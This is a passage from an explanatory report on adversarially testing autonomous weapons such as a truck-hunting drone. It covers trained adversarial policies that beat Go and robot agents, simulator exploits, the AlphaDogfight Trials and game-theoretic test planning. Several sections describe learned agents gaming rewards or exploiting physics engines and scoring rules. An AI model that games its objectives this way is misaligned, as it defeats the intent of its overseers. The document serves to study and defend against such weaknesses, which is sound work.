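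If a trained opponent fails to stop the drone, the drone may be robust or the training may have been poor. Testers can reduce this doubt by training several opponents in different ways. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes training three best responses with different methods and keeping the strongest, but treats the result as only a lower limit on exploitability. Three may be far too few. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), researchers ran 432 versions of a learned attacker, each with different training settings, against six defended systems. They listed the strongest 5% against each system, about 22 attackers, and found little overlap between the six lists. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against another.

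Testers can also check the training method. Timbers and colleagues used poker-playing programs whose exploitability they knew, and weapons testers could similarly plant a known flaw in a copy of the drone's software. If the opponent can't find the planted flaw, its failure to beat the real drone is little evidence that the drone has no flaws.

The same caution applies to comparisons between versions. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that best-response opponents earned less against later versions of a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The program may have become more robust, or its flaws may have become harder to find for the algorithm that trained those opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training methods in the same way and reports that a policy trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all of those trained against opponents.

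An opponent that never wins during training needs an easier way to start learning. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) trained a simulated attacker against the strongest published automatic defender of a simulated computer network. (Bastian is the officer who runs SABER.) They rewarded the attacker for intermediate progress as well as final damage, and had a language model suggest its broad plan. They report that this combination worked, while language models alone could not sustain attacks with several stages. They acknowledge the risk that the attacker learns to collect intermediate rewards without achieving much else.

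### The blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues provided much of the early evidence that trained opponents can beat apparently capable systems. They used simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play two-player games, including sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout. Each robot had practised against earlier versions of its rival for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained their new opponents for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

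In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the trained blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner often fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues stopped the runner from seeing the blocker's position. Without this information, the runner beat the trained blocker in 99% of games, although it lost to the normal blocker in 78%, more often than before. The trained blocker had been winning because of how the runner reacted to seeing it. Gleave and colleagues call a policy that wins this way an adversarial policy.

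They also tried opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all. These won less than 1% of the time in the running and sumo games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to defeat the robots. In the penalty shootout, however, they won as often as 30 to 50% of the time, so some of a trained goalkeeper's success there may have required no skill. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) reports a similar problem in cooperating teams, where making one member act at random greatly increased the failure rate. Testers who train a saboteur inside a drone swarm should therefore first measure how much losing one drone reduces the swarm's performance.

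The method did poorly in sumo matches between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this was because the opponent had fewer joint positions it could use to confuse its rival. But four-legged robots may also be harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger system in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*: KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and a search to examine where they lead. Without the search, it played at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimated that with 4,096 search steps per move, it was much stronger than the best human players.

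The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and the opponent they trained could only place stones or pass, like any other player. An untrained opponent would have lost every game, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

Training the first opponent took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and the opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

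The researchers then trained a second opponent against the protected version of KataGo, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 search steps, so it was not relying on a flaw in the protective rule. At 10 million steps, which can take more than an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games (95% confidence interval of about 58% to 84%).

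The opponent was otherwise a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

The trained opponent won only 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. But another of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, which was based on KataGo, and also beat Leela Zero, which the trained opponent had rarely done. Other people later used the attack against several Go programs. So if an army updates its drone and an old trained opponent no longer works against it, the army can't assume that the underlying trick has stopped working too.

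### Would an enemy ever do this?

Both opponents won by using tactics that no sensible player would choose, such as lying down in front of a robot or letting their stones be surrounded. An army might dismiss such results on the grounds that an enemy officer would never think of comparable tactics.

The history of KataGo partly supports this. The program had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did. But once an algorithm had found the ring attack, people could use it. An enemy with a captured drone and a simulator could run such an algorithm and send its troops a page of instructions.

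Some tricks are simple enough for people to find by accident. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated person shared a space with a robot that loaded boxes onto a cart, and learned that loitering around a corner made the robot freeze. A warehouse worker might discover the same thing. The contorted blocker is a less certain case, because Gleave and colleagues did not test whether a person could reproduce its effect on a real robot.

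Testers can resolve such cases by asking a human red team to try the trick on the real drone. If the team succeeds, the weakness is real, however odd the trick looks. If the team repeatedly fails, the trick may require precision that people lack, or it may exploit a fault in the simulator, a problem the next section covers.

Testers should also check that the opponent's win would count as a win in war. The approximate best response trained by Timbers and colleagues beat a Go program by exploiting the scoring at the end of the game. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the program the win. A convoy opponent that earns points whenever the drone fails to hit a truck could similarly score by keeping all its trucks in the garage, even though no fuel would reach the front.

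*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes this kind of self-sabotage in games where players do better by cooperating. In one game, an adversary trained only to lower its partner's score refused to collect any coins, so every partner scored zero and testers could not tell robust partners from fragile ones. Adversaries trained with a method that prevented self-sabotage still found a serious weakness in a cooking game, where a policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the adversary. For the convoy, testers could reward the opponent for fuel delivered and subtract the cost of lost trucks.

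### Limiting what the opponent knows

The second Go opponent played about a million games in training, mostly against copies of KataGo, while a depot commander may have seen thirty drone attacks. For a trained opponent to represent that commander, testers have to limit what it observes, how long it can watch before acting and how much it can practise.

The limit on observation applies to every decision the opponent makes. In poker, Timbers and colleagues let their opponent use the other player's policy but not see that player's cards, because seeing them would have let it do better than any legitimate best response. A similar opponent for the depot would represent an enemy who has captured the drone's software but can't read its sensors during an attack. If the simulator accidentally passed the drone's planned turn to the opponent, it would give the opponent the same foresight as the search.

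Time limits matter because an enemy who watches the system for longer understands it better but has less time to act. For example, an enemy with one night to move his fuel has to act on an imperfect prediction.

A limit on practise runs, or queries, represents how often the enemy can try something against the system and see the result. Testers can train opponents on several budgets and report how the system does against each. Wang and colleagues published such figures for computing time, with KataGo using 4,096 search steps and the rule against early passes:

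| Opponent's training compute, as a share of KataGo's | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 7.6% | 94% |
| 14.0% | 95.7% |

For a weapon, a table like this would help an army judge which enemies have the resources to carry out the attack. Timbers and colleagues similarly note that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns, even though learning to beat the strong player takes far more training.

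A computing budget is a poor measure of how much effort a human would need, though. The Go expert learned the ring attack from game records, without playing close to a million games. People also bring experience from elsewhere, while a learning algorithm may start with none. An algorithm that has practiced thirty attacks could therefore be a much weaker opponent than a commander who has seen thirty, so its failure shouldn't reassure testers.

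### An intruder with an hour to watch

Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, built an opponent that tries to break into a building patrolled by a team of robots. The building is modelled as a network of points that the robots visit repeatedly. To succeed, the intruder must spend 30, 90 or 180 seconds at one point before any robot arrives. It gets one attempt and must finish within five minutes, 20 minutes or an hour of starting to watch the robots.

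The intruder can observe where every robot is and how long ago a robot last visited each point. It has no information about the patrol strategy and starts each scenario with an untrained neural network. As it watches, it works out which earlier moments would have been good times to attack and trains the network to recognize similar ones. If an attack takes 90 seconds, the intruder has to wait 90 seconds after each moment to find out whether attacking then would have worked. It watches for at least half of the available time, then estimates whether it can still expect to find an opening. Once further delay becomes risky, it attacks as soon as the network predicts success.

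Ward and colleagues compared it with four other intruders. One attacked at a random time and place, and another went to the first point it saw a robot leave. A third used an earlier learning method. The fourth knew in advance where the robots would go, which made it equivalent to a complete search. The simulations covered four patrol strategies, three maps and teams of one to 12 robots, with 50 one-hour recordings of each combination. The table gives the share of successful break-ins, averaged over all of these and the three attack lengths.

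| Intruder | Five minutes | 20 minutes | One hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| Goes where a robot has just left | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Earlier learning method | 47% | 51% | 56% |
| New learning method | 60% | 71% | 76% |
| Knows the robots' future movements | 94% | 96% | 97% |

Learning raised the success rate over random choice by only seven percentage points when the intruder had five minutes, but by 24 when it had an hour. In these simulations, the best possible intruder with the same observations and an hour to use them would succeed between 76% and 97% of the time. The lower figure is the success rate one intruder achieved, and the upper figure comes from an intruder with impossible foresight.

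The new intruder's success rate fell from 91% against one robot to 44% against 12. Unpredictability alone did not help. Robots that chose their next point at random were the easiest to beat, at 74%, because they sometimes left large areas unvisited. The best strategy, in which robots bid for points in a kind of auction, reduced the intruder's success rate to 64%. A defender who tested only against the intruder that follows departing robots would have concluded that random patrols were better, since that intruder succeeded 25% of the time against them and 57% against the auction strategy.

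Ward and colleagues then recorded three real robots patrolling an office at random and tested the intruders on 25 recordings of 20 minutes each. For 90-second attacks, the new intruder succeeded in 84% of recordings (21) and the random one in 72% (18). For 180-second attacks, they succeeded in 68% and 56%. But for 30-second attacks, the simple intruder that followed departing robots succeeded in every recording, and the new one in 92%. They see the same general trends as in simulation, but warn that the sample is too small for strong conclusions.

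The programs worked from recordings and no intruder entered the office, so the robots could not notice an intruder and change course. The study also assumed that the intruder could watch the whole building without raising suspicion and enter at any point, as a trusted insider might. It treated every point as equally valuable and a failed break-in as no worse than staying away, whereas an enemy who expects to be shot if he fails would wait for better odds.

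Ward and colleagues write that their method is "no substitute for a true red-teaming" of a whole security system. A human red team could plan for much longer, deceive the staff and attack the computers as well as the patrol routes. The trained intruder tests only the routes, but it can test them thousands of times, and a red team could start from the gaps it finds.

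## When a simulated opponent exploits the simulator

Even if a trained opponent beats a drone thousands of times in a simulator, a real enemy might not be able to beat it on a real road. The simulator can mislead testers in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the opponent wins by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, using a tactic that would fail in reality. A miss occurs when a real enemy could defeat the drone with a tactic that the simulator can't represent, so the trained opponent never learns it.

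Suppose engineers train a simulated convoy against the truck-hunting drone. Their program lets two trucks occupy the same space, and the drone doesn't recognise the resulting shape. The convoy learns to merge its trucks and gets through every time, which is a false alarm because real trucks can't merge. The program also has no fog, so the convoy can't learn to wait for it, as a real driver might, and the test would miss any weakness the drone has in fog.

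A false alarm wastes money if engineers repair a weakness that the drone doesn't have. It can also cause a miss, in which testing fails to find a real weakness. If a simulated convoy can always escape by merging its trucks, new tactics earn it no extra reward and its training stalls. Engineers therefore have to correct the simulator's flaw and train the opponent again. A miss without a false alarm is harder to notice because testers see only good results.

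### Flaws in physics engines

Some well-known false alarms involve the physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates how objects move and collide. In a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI published in 2019, simulated seekers hunted for hiders who built shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb onto a box, grip it and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The engine allowed this because the agents moved by applying force to their own bodies, even when they were not on the ground.

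Joel Lehman and colleagues collected older cases in a paper first released in 2018. In one from the 1990s, an algorithm had to brake a landing aircraft as gently as possible. It found that the simulator recorded a force as zero when the force was too large to store. The algorithm earned an excellent score for a landing that would have wrecked a real aircraft.

Anyone watching a seeker ride a box could tell that something was wrong. But if a simulated radar's range were a few per cent too long, the opponent's behaviour might look sensible even if the error decided the battle.

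### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020, are a harder case because experts still disagree about how much of the result was realistic. Eight teams trained AI agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator around open-source flight software and supplied opponents of increasing difficulty:

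| Opponent | How it flew | What it represented |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Straight and level at a fixed speed | Cruise missile |
| Rosie | Small changes in height and speed at set times | Simple turning fight |
| BUD FSM | Recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response | Novice pilot |
| AlphaMav0 | Learned by fighting earlier versions of itself | Expert pilot |

The teams received these opponents in advance to train against. At the final event, the teams' agents fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and one another on the second. The best four then competed in a knockout tournament, and the champion fought a human pilot.

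Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, gives the rules in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow two-degree cone in front of its nose. The damage per second was

D = (3,000 − d)/2,500

where d is the distance in feet. At 500 feet, D was 1, and at 1,750 feet it was half that. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it flew below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

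Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Over the whole contest, its agent had 213 kills against other programs and died 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. The agent then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset and never got a shot. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

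### What the pilots objected to

Heron's agent often won with accurate head-on gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. Human pilots do not practise these attacks. The U.S. Air Force's air combat training rules, *AFI11-214* (2020), require attackers to stop a gun attack inside 9,000 feet if they are more than 135 degrees off the target's tail. The simulated gun worked only inside 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot in the trials would have broken this rule.

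| | AlphaDogfight simulator | Air Force training rules |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on gun attack | Scored from 3,000 down to 500 feet | Must stop inside 9,000 feet |
| Lowest altitude | 1,000 feet | 5,000 feet for unlimited manoeuvring |
| Attacker loses sight of the opponent | Impossible for the agents | Attacker turns away from the opponent's last known position |

In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander explains that the Navy also bans head-on gun attacks in training because the aircraft could collide. Most pilots therefore aren't in the habit of making them in combat. He adds that such a shot would probably miss anyway, since the pilot has about three seconds to aim while avoiding the other aircraft. Heron's agent did not have to account for its own survival, and it had perfect information throughout.

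The head-on attack could still be a real threat even though it is banned in training. The ban protects crews in peacetime, and an enemy who sends an aircraft without a pilot might accept the risk of a collision. A defender who has never practised against the tactic would be especially vulnerable to it. But the simulator may have made the attack look much more effective than it would be. Pope and colleagues point out that the agents did not really fire. They only had to reach the right position and point the nose at the target, so bullets couldn't scatter or arrive late. Their paper also doesn't list collisions among the ways to lose.

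Lockheed Martin's agent also attacked head-on. It switched among three policies, and its designers had removed any reward for getting behind the opponent from two of them. Both finalists used the same tactic, which suggests that the game's rules rewarded it and that it was not a quirk of one team's algorithm.

The simulator's clearest flaw was that it gave each agent the opponent's position, speed, attitude and health without sensor error. DeMay and colleagues call this unrealistic, although the laboratory tried to give the pilot matching information through his headset. Perfect information also kept the tests from covering some tactics, because an opponent could not break contact by flying into a cloud or deceiving a radar. The opponent also could not fire a missile or bring a second aircraft.

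At least one simplification favoured the human pilot. In the last fight, Banger used evasive manoeuvres to survive the first passes, and both aircraft then circled at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. In a real cockpit he would have been straining to stay conscious. The Navy commander could hold 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, which tired him enough that he went home and napped. He thought pilots could learn from the trials, particularly from how efficiently the agent used its energy. The 5–0 score is good evidence that an agent can outfly an expert under those rules, but testers can't derive a win rate for real aircraft from it.

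Even the computer hardware affected the results. Pope and colleagues ran the same agent in identical scenarios on different kinds of graphics processor, and a win on one sometimes became a loss on another. The processors' outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because they rounded numbers differently, and these differences grew because the agent acted 50 times a second. The team solved this by training the agent on numbers with fewer digits. A weapons tester who sees one surprising defeat should therefore first check whether it also happens on another machine.

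### From the simulator to a real fighter

The organisers planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. To prepare for this, Pope and colleagues wanted to train agents with incomplete information, randomly vary the simulator's conditions and model other types of aircraft. The later flights used the X-62A, a crewed testbed modified from an F-16. In 2023 it took part in the first dogfight between a human pilot and an AI-controlled aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

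Simulation remained part of the work. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes testing in a digital environment, using the X-62A to explore new AI behaviours quickly, and flying uncrewed aircraft for final validation. Johns Hopkins APL reported that the team spent weeks running tests before the Air Force Secretary flew in the X-62A on May 2, 2024.

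In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI*. Such a flight can show whether the real aircraft responds to the agent's commands as the simulated one did, but it can't show that the manoeuvres would defeat a missile unless the missile model is accurate, because testers don't fire live missiles at a crewed aircraft.

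Flights reported in August 2026 addressed the problem of perfect information. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. The agent found a live target using data from an operational heat-detecting infrared pod, so it had to cope with any errors and gaps in that data. However, an intercept is easier than a dogfight because the agent only has to reach a suitable position near the target. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded, the calculation used earlier for 60 drone trials would give an upper limit of 10.5% on the failure rate against similar targets.

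The testers also had to add limits that the 2020 game did not need. *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a related programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another contractor's agent on the aircraft to test enhanced safety rules. *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the testers added outside software, safety constraints and hardware within three months. Such constraints protect people, but they may block the manoeuvre that won in simulation. Testers should record each time a constraint overrides the agent, so they can distinguish a manoeuvre that failed from one that a constraint stopped. The Air Force expected to finish installing a new radar by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests early in 2027.

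In a US Navy test on December 11, 2025, two BQM-177A target drones flew autonomously over the Point Mugu Sea Range in California, linked to a virtual F/A-18 and two simulated adversary aircraft (Taylor 2026, *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort*). Testers call this a live, virtual and constructive test because it can combine real equipment, people in simulators and forces that exist only in software.

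A test like this uses real drones, so testers don't have to rely on a simulation of how the drones fly. The simulated adversaries still contain errors, and the drones' sensors can't detect aircraft that exist only as data. But a simulated aircraft can't collide with anything, so testers could also use this setup to study head-on attacks that would be too dangerous between two real aircraft.

### How testers validate a simulated threat

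Before testers rely on a simulated enemy, they need evidence that it resembles the real one. The Department of Defense sets rules for this in DoD Instruction 5000.61, which its guidebook for developmental testers covers. Validation is the assessment of how well a model represents the real world for its intended use, and accreditation is official approval for that use.

Testers would first compare a simulated enemy fighter's speed, turning circle, radar range and weapons with intelligence estimates. Where possible, they would also check these against live data, perhaps from a captured aircraft or a similar one in friendly service. Pilots and intelligence officers would then watch or fight the simulated aircraft and look for behaviour that seems wrong. Finally, an official would approve it for a stated purpose, such as comparing how far away two drones can detect it. That approval would not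 cover a dogfight, because a simulation can model the aircraft's radar accurately and still let it turn far too tightly.

Testing in simulation works best when the enemy follows a script, because testers know in advance which situations the simulator has to model accurately. A learned opponent chooses its own situations, and training favours those in which it wins. If the simulator has an error that helps the opponent, the opponent tends to learn to exploit it.

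Suppose the convoy simulator is accurate for 99% of possible tactics but wrongly lets the convoy escape with the other 1%. If validators check 50 tactics at random, the chance that they find no fault is 0.99^50, or 61%. If the opponent tries 1,000 tactics at random early in training, it is almost certain to find at least one faulty tactic, and the learning algorithm will then make it use that tactic more often. The simulator can therefore pass a properly conducted validation and still produce a false alarm soon after training starts.

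Simulator errors that hurt the opponent can hide real weaknesses in the weapon. If the simulator wrongly shows that nets never work, the opponent soon stops using them, so the results include no defeats by net to alert the testers. Further training can keep the weakness hidden for longer.

Intelligence and expert review are less useful for judging behaviour that no enemy has yet shown. Intelligence officers have no record to compare it with, and experts may reject a tactic because it looks strange, as the trained blocker's tactic did. Experts are more useful for checking what the opponent can physically do, such as how quickly a truck can reverse or what its driver can see. Retraining changes the opponent's behaviour, so testers need to either freeze the approved version or get approval for limits that every version must stay within.

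### Checking a defeat

Testers don't have to validate the whole simulator before they act on one defeat. They only need to know whether it is accurate for the tactic that won. Let V_sim be the drone's success rate against that opponent in the simulator and V_real its success rate in reality. If the simulator understates the drone's success against that opponent by no more than δ, then

V_real ≤ V_sim + δ

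If the drone succeeds in 15% of simulated attacks and δ is 15 points, it would succeed in at most 30% of real ones. Errors elsewhere in the simulator don't affect this limit. The following checks become more expensive at each step, so testers can discard many false alarms cheaply:

1. **Replay it.** Testers run the frozen opponent again with new random numbers on a different computer, and watch how it wins. This can rule out luck, rounding accidents and wins that shouldn't count, such as a convoy that never leaves its garage. It can't rule out a flaw in the simulator, because the same flaw will still be there.
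2. **Vary the uncertain parameters.** They change values such as the trucks' acceleration, the light and the camera's error within plausible ranges. This can rule out a defeat that depends on one particular setting. It can't reveal an error that every version shares.
3. **Repeat it at higher fidelity.** They use a more detailed simulator, preferably from another team, or connect the drone's real computer to simulated scenes. This can rule out a defeat caused by a simplification in the first simulator, but not one caused by an assumption that both simulators share.
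4. **Try it live.** A red team uses the tactic against the real drone with a dummy warhead. If the tactic works, the simulator can't be the explanation. If it doesn't work, the crew may have performed it badly, or the range's safety rules may have changed it.

Suppose the simulated opponent learns three ways to defeat the truck-hunting drone. In the first, trucks switch between forward and reverse several times a second. In the second, they stop in the shade of trees. In the third, they stop one after another as the drone begins its dive, and the drone keeps changing targets until it misses. The table shows how often the drone fails.

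| Check | Rapid reversing | Halting in shade | Staggered stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| Varied parameters | 8% | 70% | 75% |
| Higher fidelity | – | 15% | 70% |
| Live trial | – | – | 7 of 10 |

Rapid reversing fails once the simulated gearboxes have a realistic delay, and halting in the shade worked only because the first simulator made shadows too dark. Staggered stops work on the real drone, so the engineers have found a real weakness. The drone failed in seven of ten live trials, which gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the failure rate, from 35% to 93%. But it normally fails on only 5% of flights on an open road, and at that rate the chance of seven or more failures in ten independent flights is less than one in a million. A few live trials can therefore confirm that a tactic works, even if they can't measure precisely how often.

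When a defeat disappears at the second step, testers should retrain the opponent under the varied conditions before dismissing the defeat. The original opponent may have relied on an exact distance between trucks, while a retrained one might find a version of the tactic that tolerates real drivers' errors.

The third step can be slow. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, greater fidelity often slows processing, and some autonomous systems' software runs properly only in real time. If a simulated attack lasts ten minutes and can't run any faster, 1,000 attacks take about a week on one machine. Testers will therefore have to choose which defeats to examine in detail, starting with those an enemy could most easily cause.

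None of these checks can find a miss, because they all start with a defeat the simulator has already produced. To look for misses, testers can instead collect tactics that have beaten the drone in free play or in combat and run each one in the simulator. If the simulator cannot represent a tactic, or wrongly shows the drone succeeding against it, they have found a gap.

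## Planning tests with game theory

Red teams, searches and trained opponents can find more weaknesses than an army has time to repair. Suppose the truck-hunting drone has two. Weakness A is the staggered stops from the previous section, and weakness B is heated decoys. The testers have time to study and repair only one before the drone goes to the front. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions like this, where the testers' best choice depends on which weakness the enemy will exploit, and the enemy's best choice depends on which one they repair.

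### Three games

Each attack is itself a game between the weapon and the enemy. At the ammunition depot, for example, the commander tries to put smoke on the side the drone will attack from. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Because the drone favoured the east, a commander without lookouts could make it miss in 62% of attacks by always putting the smoke there. If the designers make the drone pick each side with equal probability, it misses in 52.5% of attacks, wherever the commander puts the smoke.

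The coin toss is a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among several options with set probabilities. If the commander also chooses at random with equal odds, neither side can gain by changing strategy, so the two strategies are in equilibrium. The coin toss doesn't help against the commander with lookouts, who still makes the drone miss in 81% of attacks. The designers would have to make the drone's approach harder for the lookouts to interpret.

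The tester plays one game against the enemy and another against the developer. In the first, the tester decides which weaknesses to test and repair, and the enemy decides which to exploit. The second is an inspection game, in which an inspector who can make only a few checks faces someone who could gain by breaking the rules. The developer may prefer not to spend money on fixing a weakness that nobody will check.

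In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. An army that fields a weapon is often the side that commits first, because the enemy can study the weapon before acting.

### Two weaknesses and one repair

The table shows the army's loss, here the number of convoys that get past the drone in a month. Repairs are imperfect, so even a repaired weakness lets some through.

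| | Enemy exploits A | Enemy exploits B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and repair A | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Test and repair B | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Minimax means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Of the two fixed plans, the minimax choice is to test A, which risks a loss of 6.

The testers can do better on average by choosing at random. If they test A with probability p, their expected loss is

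- 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p if the enemy exploits A
- 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p if he exploits B

The two expected losses are equal when p = 9/13, or 69%, and the army then expects to lose 58/13, or about 4.5, whichever weakness the enemy exploits. With any other p, one loss is higher, and the enemy could choose the weakness that causes it. In equilibrium, the enemy exploits A with probability 5/13, which keeps the army's expected loss at about 4.5 whichever test it runs.

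The 4.5 is an average loss. If the draw selects B and the enemy exploits A, the army loses 10, so a general with a single drone programme might reasonably prefer the fixed plan, which limits the loss to 6. An army that makes the same kind of choice for dozens of software updates a year has more reason to care about the average.

The enemy may know the odds, but if he learns the result of the draw, he exploits the other weakness. The expected loss then rises to (9/13) × 6 + (4/13) × 10, or about 7.2, which is worse than testing A every time. With these figures, random choice is better than the fixed plan only if the chance of a leak is below 5/9. *Online Balanced Experimental Design* (2022) makes the same distinction for experiments in general. An "oblivious" adversary knows the procedure for assigning treatments but not the assignments, while a fully adversarial one can act on all the past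 assignments.

Even without a leak, the enemy can try both weaknesses to find out which one remains. If this takes him a month and the army makes no further repairs, the random plan lets through 1.5 fewer convoys than always testing A in the first month, but 1.2 more in each later month. By the end of the third month, it has let through 0.9 more convoys in total.

Testers may not need secrecy if they divide the work. If a partial repair reduces the loss in proportion to the time spent on it, testers can spend 9/13 of their time on A and the rest on B. The expected loss is again 4.5, even if the enemy has read the test plan. Testers need a random draw only when they can't divide the repairs, for example because half a new sensor is useless.

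In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found a similar contrast in how best to divide a limited budget among sites, assuming that impact is proportional to spending. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most impact, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread it to reduce the damage he could do at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of proportional allocation.

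For the drone, suppose that in past records the enemy used A in 20% of cases and B in the rest:

| Use of testing time | Loss if the enemy keeps to past habits | Loss if he picks the worse weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 5.2 | 6 |
| All on B | 2.8 | 10 |
| 9/13 on A, 4/13 on B | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A tester who assumes that the enemy's habits won't change in response to testing would spend all the testing time on B. This plan is the best in the first column and the worst in the second.

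### What to tell the developer

In the inspection game, testers benefit from announcing part of their plan but not all of it. Suppose a contract has 20 requirements for resisting deception, each costing the developer $2 million to meet, and the testers have time to check four. If they name the four in advance, the developer can save $32 million by ignoring the other 16.

Suppose the testers instead announce that they will draw the four at random after delivery and charge $12 million for each failure they find. Each requirement then has a 20% chance of being checked, so skipping one saves the developer $2 million but costs an expected $2.4 million in penalties. The developer does better by meeting all 20. This is a Stackelberg game in which the testers commit first. They have to announce the odds and the penalty, because these give the developer a reason to do the work, but they have to keep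 the draw itself secret.

The Department of Defense's rule that developers never see the testers' independent dataset fits this reasoning. PNNL, a US national laboratory, has modeled a related game between a smuggler and the operator of a threat detector, using nuclear smuggling as an example.

The plan fails if the developer doesn't believe he'll be penalized, perhaps because the army needs drones so urgently that it will accept faulty ones. A penalty also can't make him repair a weakness he doesn't know about, so testers still need someone to look for weaknesses.

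### Adding opponents one at a time

Real test plans have far more than two options on each side, and nobody can fill in a table with every possible tactic. The double-oracle method starts with a tiny table and adds options only when one side would benefit from them. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, set out its steps:

1. Start with one option for each side.
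2. Solve the small game to find each side's equilibrium strategy.
3. For each side, find the best response to the other's strategy among all its options, including those outside the table. The procedure that finds it is called an oracle.
4. Add the two best responses to the table and repeat.
5. Stop when neither side has a better response, or when the remaining gain is too small to matter.

Suppose the drone has a third weakness, C, which lets three convoys through if the testers leave it alone and one if they repair it. Unrepaired, A still costs 10 and B costs 6. The method starts with a tester who tests A and an enemy who exploits A:

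| Round | Tester's strategy | Enemy's strategy | Tester's best response | Enemy's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test A | Exploit A | Test A (loss 2) | Exploit B (loss 6) |
| 2 | Test A | Exploit B | Test B (loss 1) | Exploit B (loss 6) |
| 3 | A or B, 9:4 | A or B, 5:8 | None better (4.5) | None better (4.5) |

The gap between the last two columns also shows how far the method is from solving the full game, because the tester's best response gives a lower limit on the loss in that game and the enemy's gives an upper limit. After the first round, the loss lies between 2 and 6. In the third, the limits meet at 4.5 and the method stops. It never adds C to the table, because C lets through only three convoys even without a repair.

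McMahan and colleagues applied the method to a robot that had to cross a hall while an opponent placed a sensor to watch it. The opponent could put the sensor in four places and point it in eight directions. On a coarse map, solving the whole game directly took 57 seconds, and the double-oracle method took two seconds. On a finer map with 92 possible placements, the direct method took nearly two and a half hours, slowed by a shortage of memory, and the double-oracle method took 18 seconds. In one solution, four placements accounted for 99% of the opponent's choices.

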